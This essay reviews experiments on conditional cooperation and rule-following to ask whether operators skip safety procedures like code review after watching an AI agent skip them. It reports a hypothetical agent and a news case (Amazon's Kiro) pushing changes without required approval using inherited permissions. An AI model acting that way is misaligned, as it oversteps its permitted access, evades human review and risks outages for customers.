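# Do Human Operators Drop Safety Procedures When an AI Coworker Ignores Them?

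## The question and the argument behind it

Workplaces that run fragile or dangerous systems depend on safety procedures, which are required steps that guard against harm but take time or cause inconvenience. For example, a second person checks a change before it goes live, someone approves each request for access to sensitive machines, or an operator shuts a process down when a certain alarm sounds. People often follow such procedures even when nobody would catch them skipping one, and social scientists have found that this is partly because of what they see others do. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, now do some of the same work as the people who must follow these procedures. Do people also follow an AI agent's example, particularly when it skips a procedure?

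In a hypothetical team, five people and one AI agent keep a payments system running. The team's rule is that a second person must read and approve every change before it goes live, which usually takes half an hour and sometimes an afternoon. The agent has permission to push changes directly, and it does so several times a day with no review. One of the five, the agent's operator, works with it and supervises it, and must follow the review rule like the other four. The operator sees the agent's changes go live. Late one Thursday, the operator has a two-line fix ready, but the only colleague who could review it has gone home. The question is whether a month of working beside the agent makes the operator more likely to push the fix without review.

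The rule in this example is ordinary. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter on software security, Google engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues define code review as having a second person look over a change before anyone checks it in or deploys it. They want review to be mandatory because an attacker would opt out of a voluntary one, and they worry about well-meaning engineers who deploy unreviewed code as well as malicious ones. Google requires approval from at least one engineer other than the author for most of its own source code.

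The agent also has a real counterpart. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, caused a roughly 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but according to Gizmodo, it inherited the unusually broad permissions of the engineer it was working with and pushed the change without approval. Amazon denies that AI was at fault. It blames a person's misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The dispute over the cause of this outage doesn't address what happens to the habits of engineers who work beside such an agent.

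### Norms, beliefs and peer effects

The word "norm" covers two things, and Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990) that mixing them up had caused much of the confusion in social psychology about norms. A descriptive norm is what most people in a setting do. An injunctive norm is what most people there approve or disapprove of. If four of the five people on the payments team send every change to review, review is the team's descriptive norm. If four of the five would think badly of a colleague who skipped it, the team has an injunctive norm against skipping.

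Descriptive and injunctive norms usually go together, but they influence people for different reasons. A descriptive norm works as evidence about what is effective: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An injunctive norm works through the prospect of approval or reproach. One can change without the other. Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which most people condemn, and changed only the descriptive norm. They scattered handbills, wrappers and paper cups around a hospital parking garage at some hours and swept it clean at others, then watched what drivers did with a flyer tucked under the windscreen wiper. The software equivalent would be a deployment log full of unreviewed changes at a company whose engineers all call review essential.

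Norms are facts about a group, and a person can only act on an estimate of them. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo therefore measure beliefs in *Why people follow rules* (2025). A descriptive belief is a person's estimate of how many others follow a rule, and a normative belief is their estimate of how many others disapprove of breaking it. The operator might think that three of the four human colleagues always wait for review (a descriptive belief) and that all four would object to anyone who didn't (a normative belief). A normative belief differs from the operator's own opinion of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the two kinds of belief empirical and normative expectations. It notes that what people think others expect often affects behaviour when their private opinion does not.

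Such estimates can be badly wrong. The Encyclopedia describes a survey in which the landlords all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, an operator who sees every push by the agent but few of their colleagues' reviews could come to think the team is less strict than it is.

A peer effect is the change in a person's behaviour caused by seeing what peers do. Suppose an operator used to send 19 of every 20 changes to review, but sends only 15 of every 20 after a new colleague arrives who never sends any. The drop is a peer effect if the colleague's example caused it. If a tight deadline arrived in the same week, the deadline may have caused some or all of the drop.

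### Copying a norm, and three things that resemble it

The agent could lead the operator to skip review in ways that have little to do with norms. If the agent relays a message that the release manager wants the fix live in five minutes, and the operator pushes it, the operator is obeying an order. If the agent rates the two-line fix as harmless and recommends going ahead, and the operator agrees, the operator is taking advice. An operator who knows that the agent runs two thousand automated tests on every change, and decides that a human reader would add nothing, is trusting a tool. When the operator copies a norm, the agent has given no instruction or recommendation, and the operator may have no opinion about its tests. The operator sees changes go live unreviewed, concludes that this is how people work here, and does the same.

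Copying a descriptive norm is hardest to distinguish from taking advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses the usual division between informational conformity, where people go along because they assume the others are more likely to be right, and normative conformity, where they go along to avoid social costs and gain acceptance. Taking advice is informational. Copying a descriptive norm is partly informational too, because other people's habits are evidence of what works. But advice on Thursday's fix applies only to that fix, whereas a belief about how the team generally handles changes should also influence how an operator handles next week's change, on which the agent has offered no view.

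*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cautions that when an AI system influences people's decisions, the result seems to mirror ordinary social conformity, but the mechanism may differ. Counting skipped reviews would therefore not be enough to show that the operator had copied a norm, since several other explanations predict the same count.

The question here is whether human operators imitate an AI coworker. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) tests a different case, in which AI agents imitate one another.

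### The argument in four premises

The reason to expect imitation comes from experiments on people watching people. Carrying it over to the payments team takes four premises:

1. Many people follow a costly rule only if enough others follow it.
2. Workplace safety procedures are rules of this kind.
3. An AI agent's conduct counts as part of what "others" do.
4. Operators see whether the agent complies.

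Conclusion: an AI agent that ignores safety procedures lowers operators' compliance with them.

The behaviour in premise 1 is called conditional rule-following. Gächter and colleagues express it as a function, d(b_d), where b_d is the share of others whom a person believes to be following the rule and d is whether that person then follows it. Some people follow the rule at every value of b_d and some break it at every value, so others' behaviour does not affect what they do. The argument depends on the people in between, who comply when b_d is above some threshold and stop when it falls below. A matching function, n(b_n), relates compliance to beliefs about disapproval.

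According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe both that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. If this is right, the agent could undermine the norm just by leading the operator to stop believing that others wait for review, without persuading anyone that skipping it is acceptable.

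There is a natural case for premise 2. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) lists health and safety guidelines among the rules that serve a collective interest but require time, effort or money from the individual. Code review fits this description, since the code's author has to wait and customers get most of the benefit. But the experiments that isolate conditional rule-following use rules that are pointless by design. In one common task, participants must wait at an on-screen traffic light while their payment falls every second, and jumping the light hurts nobody. Skipping code review can take down a payments system, and the engineer can lose their job. Gächter and colleagues identify four motives for following a rule: respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations, and concern for others. The basic traffic-light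 task removes concern for others and makes the incentives favour breaking the rule. In a workplace, incentives and concern for others may both give an operator good reasons to comply, and those reasons could keep the operator following the procedure after everyone else had dropped it.

Compliance at work also comes in degrees. Spradlin and colleagues warn that review can become rubber-stamping when the reviewer doesn't understand the change. An operator influenced by the agent might keep requesting reviews but stop caring whether anyone reads the code, and this lapse wouldn't appear in a record of approvals.

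The human experiments help least with premise 3. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) study a related question, whether rule-breakers influence people more when they belong to the same group, but all their rule-breakers are human. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that researchers have mixed views on whether machines create conformity pressure at all. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that familiar social mechanisms may change when a machine takes part, and that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate yet feel less obliged to cooperate in return. The operator might decide that the review rule is for people and that the agent works under a different one, or might see the agent as equipment whose behaviour reveals nothing about colleagues. In the Kiro case, Gizmodo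 reports, the agent was being treated as an extension of the engineer. An unreviewed push by such an agent is closer to the engineer's own act than to a peer's example.

The agent's conduct can still change an operator's normative belief, even if the operator never counts the agent as a peer. Somebody gave the agent permission to push without review, so the operator may infer that management doesn't much mind unreviewed pushes.

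If the agent does count as one of the others, it is unclear how much. Suppose the operator's four human teammates always wait for review and the fifth teammate, the agent, never does. Then 80% of the teammates comply. But if the agent pushes 60 of the 100 changes that the operator sees in a week, only 40% of those changes went through review. An operator who follows the rule as long as at least half of "what others do" complies would keep following it when counting teammates but drop it when counting changes. Experiments with human peers rarely face this problem, because each peer usually makes one choice.

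Premise 4 is not trivial, because a missing approval is easy to overlook. An unreviewed push may leave only a log line much like that of a reviewed push, and a violation that nobody notices cannot change anyone's beliefs. Some systems also prevent such violations. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that live environments reject any change that lacks proof that it passed the required steps. Under such a control, neither the agent nor the operator can skip review except through an emergency override, so the argument applies only to procedures that people are able to skip.

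Even if all four premises hold, the effect could reverse in a careful team. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place would make people litter *less*, because it draws attention to how clean everything else is. Similarly, one agent that conspicuously skips review among four people who never do might remind the operator that review is the team's norm.

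The argument's premises also seem to imply that an agent that always waits for review will raise the operator's compliance, but there are reasons to doubt this. A team that already sends nearly everything to review has little room to improve. The operator may also take the agent's compliance for granted, as the result of a setting somebody chose. And waiting doesn't burden the agent in any way a person would recognise, so the fact that it waits is poor evidence that review is worth an afternoon's delay.

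Answering both questions requires one group of operators working beside an agent that follows safety procedures, one beside an agent that skips them, and one with no agent. Without the third group, a difference between the first two could come from the good example, the bad one or both. Molleman and colleagues used this design with human peers. Some participants saw nobody, and others saw a peer who followed, bent or broke the rule.

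No published experiment does the same with operators and AI agents, so the answer has to be inferred from several kinds of study. Cooperation games and costly-rule tasks bear on premise 1, and research on safety at work bears on premise 2. The evidence for premise 3 comes from experiments that put machines into human groups and from cases in which people copied risky behaviour from a machine. Premise 4 depends on what the logs, approval screens and permissions of actual agents let an operator see.

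## Conditional cooperation: giving as much as others give

Much of the evidence that people do their share only if others do theirs comes from the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains if everyone contributes. Code review is similar, since one engineer bears the delay and others get most of the benefit. But nobody tells the players in the game to contribute, so it can show whether people match others' sacrifices, but not whether they obey a rule only as much as others do.

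Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a version that many later researchers have copied. Four players get 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. A player who contributes g tokens earns:

20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

Each contributed token costs the giver one token and pays 0.4 to every player, including the giver. The giver therefore loses 0.6 tokens on it, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6 tokens for one. If every player gives either everything or nothing, the earnings are:

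| Players who give all 20 | Each giver earns | Each player who gives nothing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Each player earns 32 if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives. But if one player free rides by giving nothing while the other three give everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns most by giving nothing, so selfish players who understood the game would all keep their tokens. In the 2001 experiment, players gave an average of 6.7 of their 20 tokens.

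### What people would do at each level of giving

A single contribution doesn't show whether someone who gives five tokens is matching what they expect from the others or would give five whatever the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues separated these cases with a variant of the strategy method, in which participants state what they would do for each possible behaviour of the others. Each participant first made an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20.

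Both answers could affect how much money participants earned. A die roll picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, and the other three contributed what they had first chosen. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth player contributed the amount in their table for an average of 6. Participants played only once, with anonymous groupmates, so they could not build a reputation by giving. A selfish player who understood the game would have written zero in all 21 rows.

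Of the 44 Zurich students, 13 did exactly that. Another 22, half of the total, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four people matched the others exactly in every row. The conditional cooperators mostly gave slightly less than the others, and only about 12% of their entries were higher.

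*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of this work, with more than 7,000 observations, and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, at 62% of participants on average, and that free riding was frequent. People who give a substantial amount regardless of what others do were very rare. This matters for the argument about AI agents because a bad example would not change what such people give.

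Conditional cooperators differ widely, however. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report that the 551 participants in an earlier set of studies filled in 397 different tables. About 39% were "strong" conditional cooperators, who match others one for one or nearly so. "Weak" conditional cooperators give roughly half of what others give, so a bad example should reduce their giving by about half as much.

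### How one free rider can unravel a group

Suppose that in a group of four, three players each give the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. The three matchers start by giving 20 tokens each. In the second round, each gives the average of 20, 20 and 0, which is 13.3. In the third, each gives the average of 13.3, 13.3 and 0, which is 8.9. Their contributions keep shrinking by a third every round, and by the ninth round each gives less than one token. None of the three has become more selfish, since they have followed the same rule throughout.

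Contributions can fall even in a group with no free riders. If all four players start by giving 20 and then give 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, they give 18, then 16.2, and so on. Fischbacher and colleagues proposed that free riders and this self-serving tendency to give slightly less than others together explain why contributions fall in almost every repeated public goods game. Their explanation depends on people's tables staying the same as they gain experience. The only check in the 2001 experiment was a questionnaire afterwards, in which participants filled in a hypothetical table almost identical to their first.

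If the fourth member is an AI agent, the outcome depends on how much weight the other three give its contribution. If they count it like a person's, contributions fall as above. If they ignore it, each matches the two other people, and all three keep giving 20. If they give it half the weight of a person's, the average is 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 in the second round and 12.8 in the third, so contributions still fall, but more slowly. Games among humans cannot measure how much weight people give an AI agent.

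Safety procedures also differ from tokens in that an engineer either sends a given change to review or doesn't. If people follow a rule only when enough others do, compliance can still unravel, but less predictably than among matchers. In the payments team, 80% of each engineer's teammates comply as long as only the agent skips review. Suppose one engineer waits for review only if at least 90% of the others do. That engineer stops, and the remaining four now see 60% compliance. If one of them needs 70%, that person stops as well, and the last three see 40%. If each of those three needs half, review collapses. But if the most demanding engineer had needed only 75%, none of them would have stopped. The average threshold matters less here than the thresholds of the one or two people quickest to stop.

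Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) offer a rival explanation for why contributions decline. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, they varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see what their groupmates gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see their groupmates' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin concluded that players are mostly learning that giving costs them money. The equivalent at work would be an engineer who, without anyone setting a bad example, skips one review, notices that nothing broke, and skips the next.

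### The objection from computer groupmates

Researchers have long suspected that some contributions are mistakes. Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* divides the usual explanations into social motives, such as altruism and reciprocity, and confusion about the game's incentives. Confusion can lead people to match others' contributions as well as to make random errors. Someone might misread the game as a joint venture in which contributing is profitable only if others contribute too. If they cared only about their own earnings, they would give more when others gave more, and would look just like a conditional cooperator. The strategy method may encourage this mistake, because participants given a form with 21 boxes can take it as a sign that their answers should differ.

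One way to test for confusion is to replace the groupmates with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so fairness and kindness give no reason to contribute. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with humans. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more. Passing the standard control questions did not guarantee that a participant understood the game. All 44 students in the 2001 paper answered ten such questions correctly, but this finding makes their answers weaker evidence that they understood it.

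The two early computer studies that used the strategy method had only 40 and 72 participants, and had to compare them with people from other experiments. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin fixed both problems in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022). Their 845 participants each filled in the table twice, once for three human groupmates and once for three computers. The instructions stated that each computer would pick a random number from 0 to 20 and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Before the computer game, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were "in a group with the computer only".

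Participants were almost as likely to be conditional cooperators with computers (69%) as with human groupmates (76%). Free riding rose from 10% with humans to 17% with computers. The average contribution across the contribution table was 6.8 tokens with humans and 6.0 with computers, or 89% as much. Some participants saw a form already filled in with zeros, so giving the computers nothing took no effort, but 70% of them still changed the numbers to give something.

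Every participant had both human and computer groupmates, so Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin could also classify individuals. A person who matches what others give out of fairness should match humans and give nothing to computers. Only 7% of participants did this. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% matched both. The researchers call this last group *Homo irrationalis* and conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated fair-minded cooperation.

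They do not claim that confusion explains everything, and they discuss other explanations. People may be so used to cooperating that they do it even where it makes no sense. Some may not have believed they were really playing with computers, although the laboratory forbids deception and had told participants so. The 7% figure depends on ruling out such explanations, because a person who matched humans out of fairness and computers out of habit would count as irrational. It is better read as a low estimate of genuine conditional cooperation, and the 76% as a high one.

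### Are the matchers confused?

Changing the incentives is a good way to tell a confused matcher from an informed one. Fallucchi and colleagues added games in which giving a moderate amount is best even for a selfish player. In one, a player always earns most by giving seven tokens. If the others give three each, a player who matches them instead of giving seven earns 16.19 rather than 16.67 and leaves each groupmate 1.60 worse off. If the others give 15 each, a player who matches them earns less than by giving seven but benefits the group.

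Someone who matched numbers without understanding the game would give 3 in the first case and 15 in the second. Most of the strong conditional cooperators gave about 7 and 15. They matched the others' contributions one for one when this made the group better off, and otherwise gave whatever earned them the most. They did this even in games where the amount that earned them the most rose or fell with the others' contributions, which is hard to get right by accident. Fallucchi and colleagues take this as evidence that these people were following a norm of cooperation.

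This reply is the most convincing, but it covers a limited group. Strong conditional cooperators were a quarter of the participants, and most of them passed the test, so the test identifies between an eighth and a quarter of all participants as informed matchers, well above 7% and well below 76%. Many of the weaker matchers could still have been confused.

A more direct approach is to tell people which strategy earns them the most. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave about half of their 93 participants an extra paragraph explaining that giving nothing maximises one's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns most if everyone gives everything. Of those who read it, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who didn't. If matching came mainly from not knowing the selfish strategy, the paragraph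 should have reduced it. However, people who read the paragraph did not score significantly better on the control questions either, so it may not have taught them much. Ordinary contributions averaged about nine tokens without the paragraph, and the sample was so small that they would have had to fall by nearly four tokens for the experiment to detect the change reliably.

The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the 2016 study. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported two experiments with extra training, in which participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants contributed significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of types differed significantly between the two. Wang and colleagues concluded that social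 preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggested that social norms may be the main motive for contributions to computers.

A significant difference does not settle much, because Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had also found one and thought it too small to matter. The argument depends on how many participants were still confused after the training. Wang and colleagues put this at 2.5% in one experiment and 4% in the other, based on a question about how much a player should give to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 tokens in total. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment got a different question wrong. That question, from the 2016 study, asks whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others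 contribute. It doesn't, and anyone who fully understood the game would have got both questions right.

Strømland and colleagues think that some people wrongly believe their own choice can influence the others' choices within the same round. Such people could know that giving zero is best once the others have contributed, yet still give something in the hope that the others will too. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers to this question and people's types, but with 72 participants they had little chance of detecting one. In an earlier study of 2,042 people who had also passed a quiz, about 40% answered a similar question incorrectly, and they were distributed differently across the types than those who answered correctly.

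Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiments had no comparison group with ordinary training, so nobody could tell whether the extra training had reduced confusion. They also noted that participants had still given the computers a substantial amount. In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation. This seems sensible advice for future experiments, but it leaves open how much of the matching in past ones came from confusion.

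Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure how much each motive contributes. All their groups consisted of four humans, which removes any doubt about who receives the money. What varied was where the other three members' contributions came from, and which number the participant was responding to:

| Source of the other members' contributions | Number the participant responds to | Motives that could produce matching |
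|---|---|---|
| The members' own choices | Average of those contributions | Reciprocity, conformity, dislike of unequal earnings, confusion |
| Choices of three people outside the group | Average of those contributions | Conformity, dislike of unequal earnings, confusion |
| Random numbers | Average of those contributions | Dislike of unequal earnings, confusion |
| Random numbers | Average of three unrelated random numbers | Confusion |

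"Confusion" here includes anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. Each row removes one motive, so the drop in matching from one row to the next measures how much that motive contributed, assuming the motives' effects add up. Participants responded strongly even to the unrelated random numbers. Confusion and anchoring accounted for about two-thirds of the matching, dislike of unequal earnings for a quarter and conformity for a tenth. Reciprocity, or kindness in return for kindness, accounted for almost none. When Katuščák and Miklánek compared separate groups of people instead, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59%, or 45% among participants who clearly understood the instructions.

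The conformity share is the most relevant figure for norms because conformity here means following what other people chose, regardless of who gains. That is the closest behavior in the game to copying a descriptive norm. The share was only a tenth, and its statistical significance was borderline, so the public goods game gives premise 1 only modest support even when all the peers are human. The share might be larger in a team whose members know one another and work together every day, since these participants were responding to an average of strangers' choices.

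The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the view of Fallucchi and colleagues, who thought that norm compliance explained their results better than a dislike of unequal earnings did. The disagreement may be partly about words, because a rule such as "match the others when it helps the group" is a norm about cooperating, but someone who follows it need not copy choices made by people outside the group.

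### What this means for an AI coworker

If people match computers because they are confused, the computer experiments are weak evidence that machines can set norms. Participants would have been looking for the answer that paid best and using whatever number was on the screen, as people did with Katuščák and Miklánek's unrelated random numbers. They would not have been treating the computers as group members whose conduct showed how to behave. An experienced engineer knows that review takes an afternoon and what it protects against, and so has less reason to look to the agent's behavior for clues. A new hire who doesn't yet know what review is for might well do so, but that would be closer to taking the agent's advice than to copying a norm.

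The same experiments would be much stronger evidence if people match computers out of a social habit. The computers in the 2022 experiment picked numbers at random, and participants knew this. If people automatically match even those, an agent that works beside them all day would probably influence them too. But this only applies if people give less when the computer gives less. Someone who gives computers a steady amount because "one ought to contribute" is following a norm learned from people, and a badly behaved machine would not change that. Participants in the 2022 experiment did adjust to what the computers gave, nearly as closely as they did with people. The average correlation between their own contributions and their groupmates' was 0.60 with computers and 0.68 with people.

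A dislike of unequal earnings would not carry over well to an AI agent, which earns nothing and has no time of its own to lose. Engineers who resent waiting while a colleague pushes ahead may not resent software for doing the same. They might still resent the agent's operator, whose work goes live sooner than theirs.

The informed matchers that Fallucchi and colleagues identified would be the least likely to copy an agent that skips safety procedures. They stopped matching others' contributions when doing so would hurt them as well as the group. If an unreviewed push could bring down the payments system and get the engineer fired, copying the agent would be like giving three tokens when giving seven is better for everyone, and these people would presumably keep sending their changes to review. They would be more likely to copy the agent when skipping a step saves them time and mostly puts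 others at risk.

How people respond may also depend on what kind of machine they think they face. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* describes an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player is tempted to defect although both would do better if both cooperated. Participants cooperated with a computer about as often as with a person, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the computer, unlike the wheel, could learn from participants' earlier choices. These participants knew nothing about how the computer made its decisions, whereas participants in the 2022 public goods experiment knew that their computer chose at random, and most still matched what it gave. Neither group faced anything like an AI agent that writes code and explains its changes. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI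 Cooperation* (2026) comes closer, with a public goods game in which one group member is labelled as an AI.

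## Following a costly rule after seeing others break it

An engineer who pushes a change without review is breaking a rule. Public goods games don't test this kind of choice, because a player can keep all 20 tokens without breaking any rule. To study rule-following, economists and psychologists instead use tasks in which obeying an explicit instruction costs people money.

These tasks are closer to a safety procedure than public goods games are, because someone in authority states a rule and each person either obeys it, at a cost, or doesn't. In public goods games, participants may copy others out of fairness or because they mistake the game for a joint venture. Neither reason applies here, because one participant's choice doesn't affect what anyone else earns. But in the basic form of these tasks, unlike in a real safety procedure, obeying the rule protects nobody.

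Matching other people's gifts is also only weakly related to obeying a rule. Gächter and colleagues asked thousands of participants in a rule-following task how they would play a simple cooperation game. After adjusting for age, personality and similar factors, conditional cooperators followed the rule only 2.5 percentage points more often than everyone else.

### The traffic light task

In Gächter and colleagues' main task, each participant moves a circle across a screen. One click sends it to a red stop light, and a second click sends it on to the finish. Participants start with a dollar and lose five cents every second until they finish. The light turns green after 12 seconds, so someone who waits earns about 35 cents, while someone who goes straight through on red earns about 85. Participants read that they will earn the most by finishing as fast as possible, and that "the rule is to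 wait at the stop light until it turns green."

Gächter and colleagues interpret behaviour in the task with a framework called CRISP, which treats conformity with a rule (C) as a function of their four motives for following one:

C = f(R, I, S, P)

R stands for respect for rules as such, I for incentives, S for social expectations and P for social preferences (concern for others). Only R and S give people a reason to wait in the basic task, so anyone who waits must be acting out of respect for the rule, because of what they think others do or approve of, or by mistake.

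Most people waited. Compliance was 70% among the 4,970 participants who went straight to the task, and 58% among the 2,762 who first had to work out what they would earn by waiting and by jumping. Some compliance therefore comes from not thinking about the money, but most of it remains when people do. Compliance was also about 60% among students in a Nottingham laboratory, and in a version with no traffic light, where participants had to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

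An attempt to repeat the result in 2021 failed, with only 25% of participants complying. Gächter and colleagues distrust this run because 60% of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Two studies on other recruitment platforms found compliance of 55% and 58%, so it seems reasonable to set the 2021 run aside. Still, only 15% of the participants who remembered the task complied, compared with 32% of newcomers. The returning participants may have been unusual, but people may also comply less with a pointless rule as they become familiar with it.

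### How compliance depends on beliefs about others

Gächter and colleagues used the strategy method to measure conditional rule-following directly. About 160 people said whether they would wait or jump in each of five cases, which ranged from 0–20% of others following the rule to 81–100%. Their pay depended on their answer for the case that matched what earlier participants had actually done.

When almost nobody else complied, 28.5% of people chose to wait. When almost everyone did, 56% chose to wait. Individual answers fell into four groups:

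| Response to other people's compliance | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 20% |
| Never follow it | 34% |
| Follow it once enough others do | 31% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% |

Beliefs about disapproval had a slightly weaker effect. Compliance was 35% when people believed hardly anyone disapproved of jumping the light, and 56% when they believed nearly everyone did.

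Premise 1 of the argument about AI agents is that many people (here, about three in ten) follow a costly rule only if enough others do. A coworker's example would make no difference to the 54% who always or never comply.

These answers also suggest how far compliance could fall. Suppose that compliance rises in a straight line between the two extreme cases as people believe more others comply, and that everyone starts out believing 60% of others do. About 46% would then comply. If they all learned this, compliance would fall to 41%, and after a few more rounds it would settle at about 38%. It wouldn't reach zero, because some people always comply. The exact level is unreliable, since people who did the real task complied more often than these answers imply. But in a team with some unconditional rule-followers, a bad example should reduce compliance with safety procedures without eliminating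 it.

### Watching other people jump the light

Seeing other people break a rule might affect people more than choosing what to do in a list of cases, so Gächter and colleagues ran a larger experiment with three rounds. Participants did the task alone, then with other people in view, then alone again. In the second round, 7,312 of them saw between one and six extra circles on their screen, which replayed the moves of real earlier participants. The round had 27 versions, which differed in how many peers waited and how many jumped. Another 420 participants saw no peers in any round.

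In the second round, 77% of participants waited at the light when they saw no peers, and 55% waited when they saw six peers who all jumped it. Gächter and colleagues estimate that a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more peers lowered compliance by around eight percentage points, though the effect varied with group size. The drop was seven or eight points in groups of two to four, 5.6 points in groups of five and 3.0 points in groups of six, and none of these drops was statistically significant by itself after correction for the number of comparisons. A rule-breaker who was the only peer in view lowered compliance by 14.4 points. Compliance depended mostly on the share of peers who broke the rule, rather than their number.

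Some of the 27 versions closely match the payments team, where the operator works with four human colleagues and one agent. The table shows which of Gächter and colleagues' estimated effects would apply if the operator treated the agent like a human peer.

| What the operator sees | Closest version of the experiment | Compliance compared with seeing no peers |
|---|---|---|
| Four careful colleagues and no agent | Four peers, all wait | +5.9 points |
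| Four careful colleagues and an agent that waits for review | Five peers, all wait | +5.5 points |
| Four careful colleagues and an agent that skips review | Five peers, one jumps | −5.6 points |
| A stream of changes, 60% of them unreviewed | Five peers, three jump | −17.0 points |
| Only an agent that skips review | One peer, who jumps | −14.4 points |

Adding a review-skipping agent to a careful team corresponds to moving from the first row to the third, a drop of 11.5 points. This is about twice the drop measured against an empty screen, because the operator also loses the small benefit of seeing everyone comply. Adding an agent that waits for review changes almost nothing. The fourth row applies to an operator who counts changes instead of teammates, and the fifth to one who works alone with the agent. If people do count an agent as a peer, one that skips review should therefore do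 the most damage where the operator sees few human colleagues.

### Why good examples add so little

Seeing peers break the rule affected compliance much more than seeing them follow it. Seeing only compliant peers raised compliance by two to six points, depending on the number of peers, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Seeing only rule-breakers lowered compliance by 14 to 22 points.

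Bad examples may have had more effect than good ones partly because they were more surprising. When Gächter and colleagues paid a separate group to guess how many participants had followed the rule, the median guess was 60%. Peers who all comply are 40 points above that guess, and peers who all break the rule are 60 points below it. But this difference would make bad examples only one and a half times as powerful as good ones, and the measured gap is far larger. The rest of the gap may exist because good examples had few people left to persuade. Only 23% of participants jumped the light in the second round when they could see no peers, and many of them would probably have jumped whatever others did.

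Good examples seem to matter more when there is a bad one to offset. Compliance fell by 19.3 points when people saw only two rule-breakers, and by 13.6 points when they also saw one compliant peer. With one, three, four or five rule-breakers, the fall was about four to seven points smaller when a compliant peer was present. Gächter and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so they are only suggestive. If they are real, a colleague who visibly waits for review would do some good in a team where the agent doesn't wait, but would make little difference in a team where everyone does.

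### After the bad example has gone

In the third round, participants did the task alone again, and those who had seen peers break the rule were still more likely to break it themselves. While peers were in view, estimated compliance was 19 points lower when all of them broke the rule than when none did. In the third round, the gap was 12 points. By then, the exact share of rule-breakers no longer mattered much. The main difference was between people who had seen only compliant peers and people who had seen any rule-breaker.

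An influence that lasts after the peers have gone looks more like a changed belief about the rule than momentary pressure. If the same thing happened on the payments team, removing the agent would not immediately restore the operator's old habits. But the task took only five to seven minutes and participants saw their peers once, so we can't tell whether the effect would fade by the next morning or build over a month of daily exposure.

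Repetition alone did not reduce compliance. Among people who never saw any peers, compliance rose between the first and second rounds, from 74% to 84% without the questions about earnings and from 50% to 63% with them, and then stayed roughly level. In public goods games, by contrast, contributions usually fall with experience, perhaps because players learn that giving costs them money. Participants in the traffic light task had less to learn because they could see from the start what waiting would cost.

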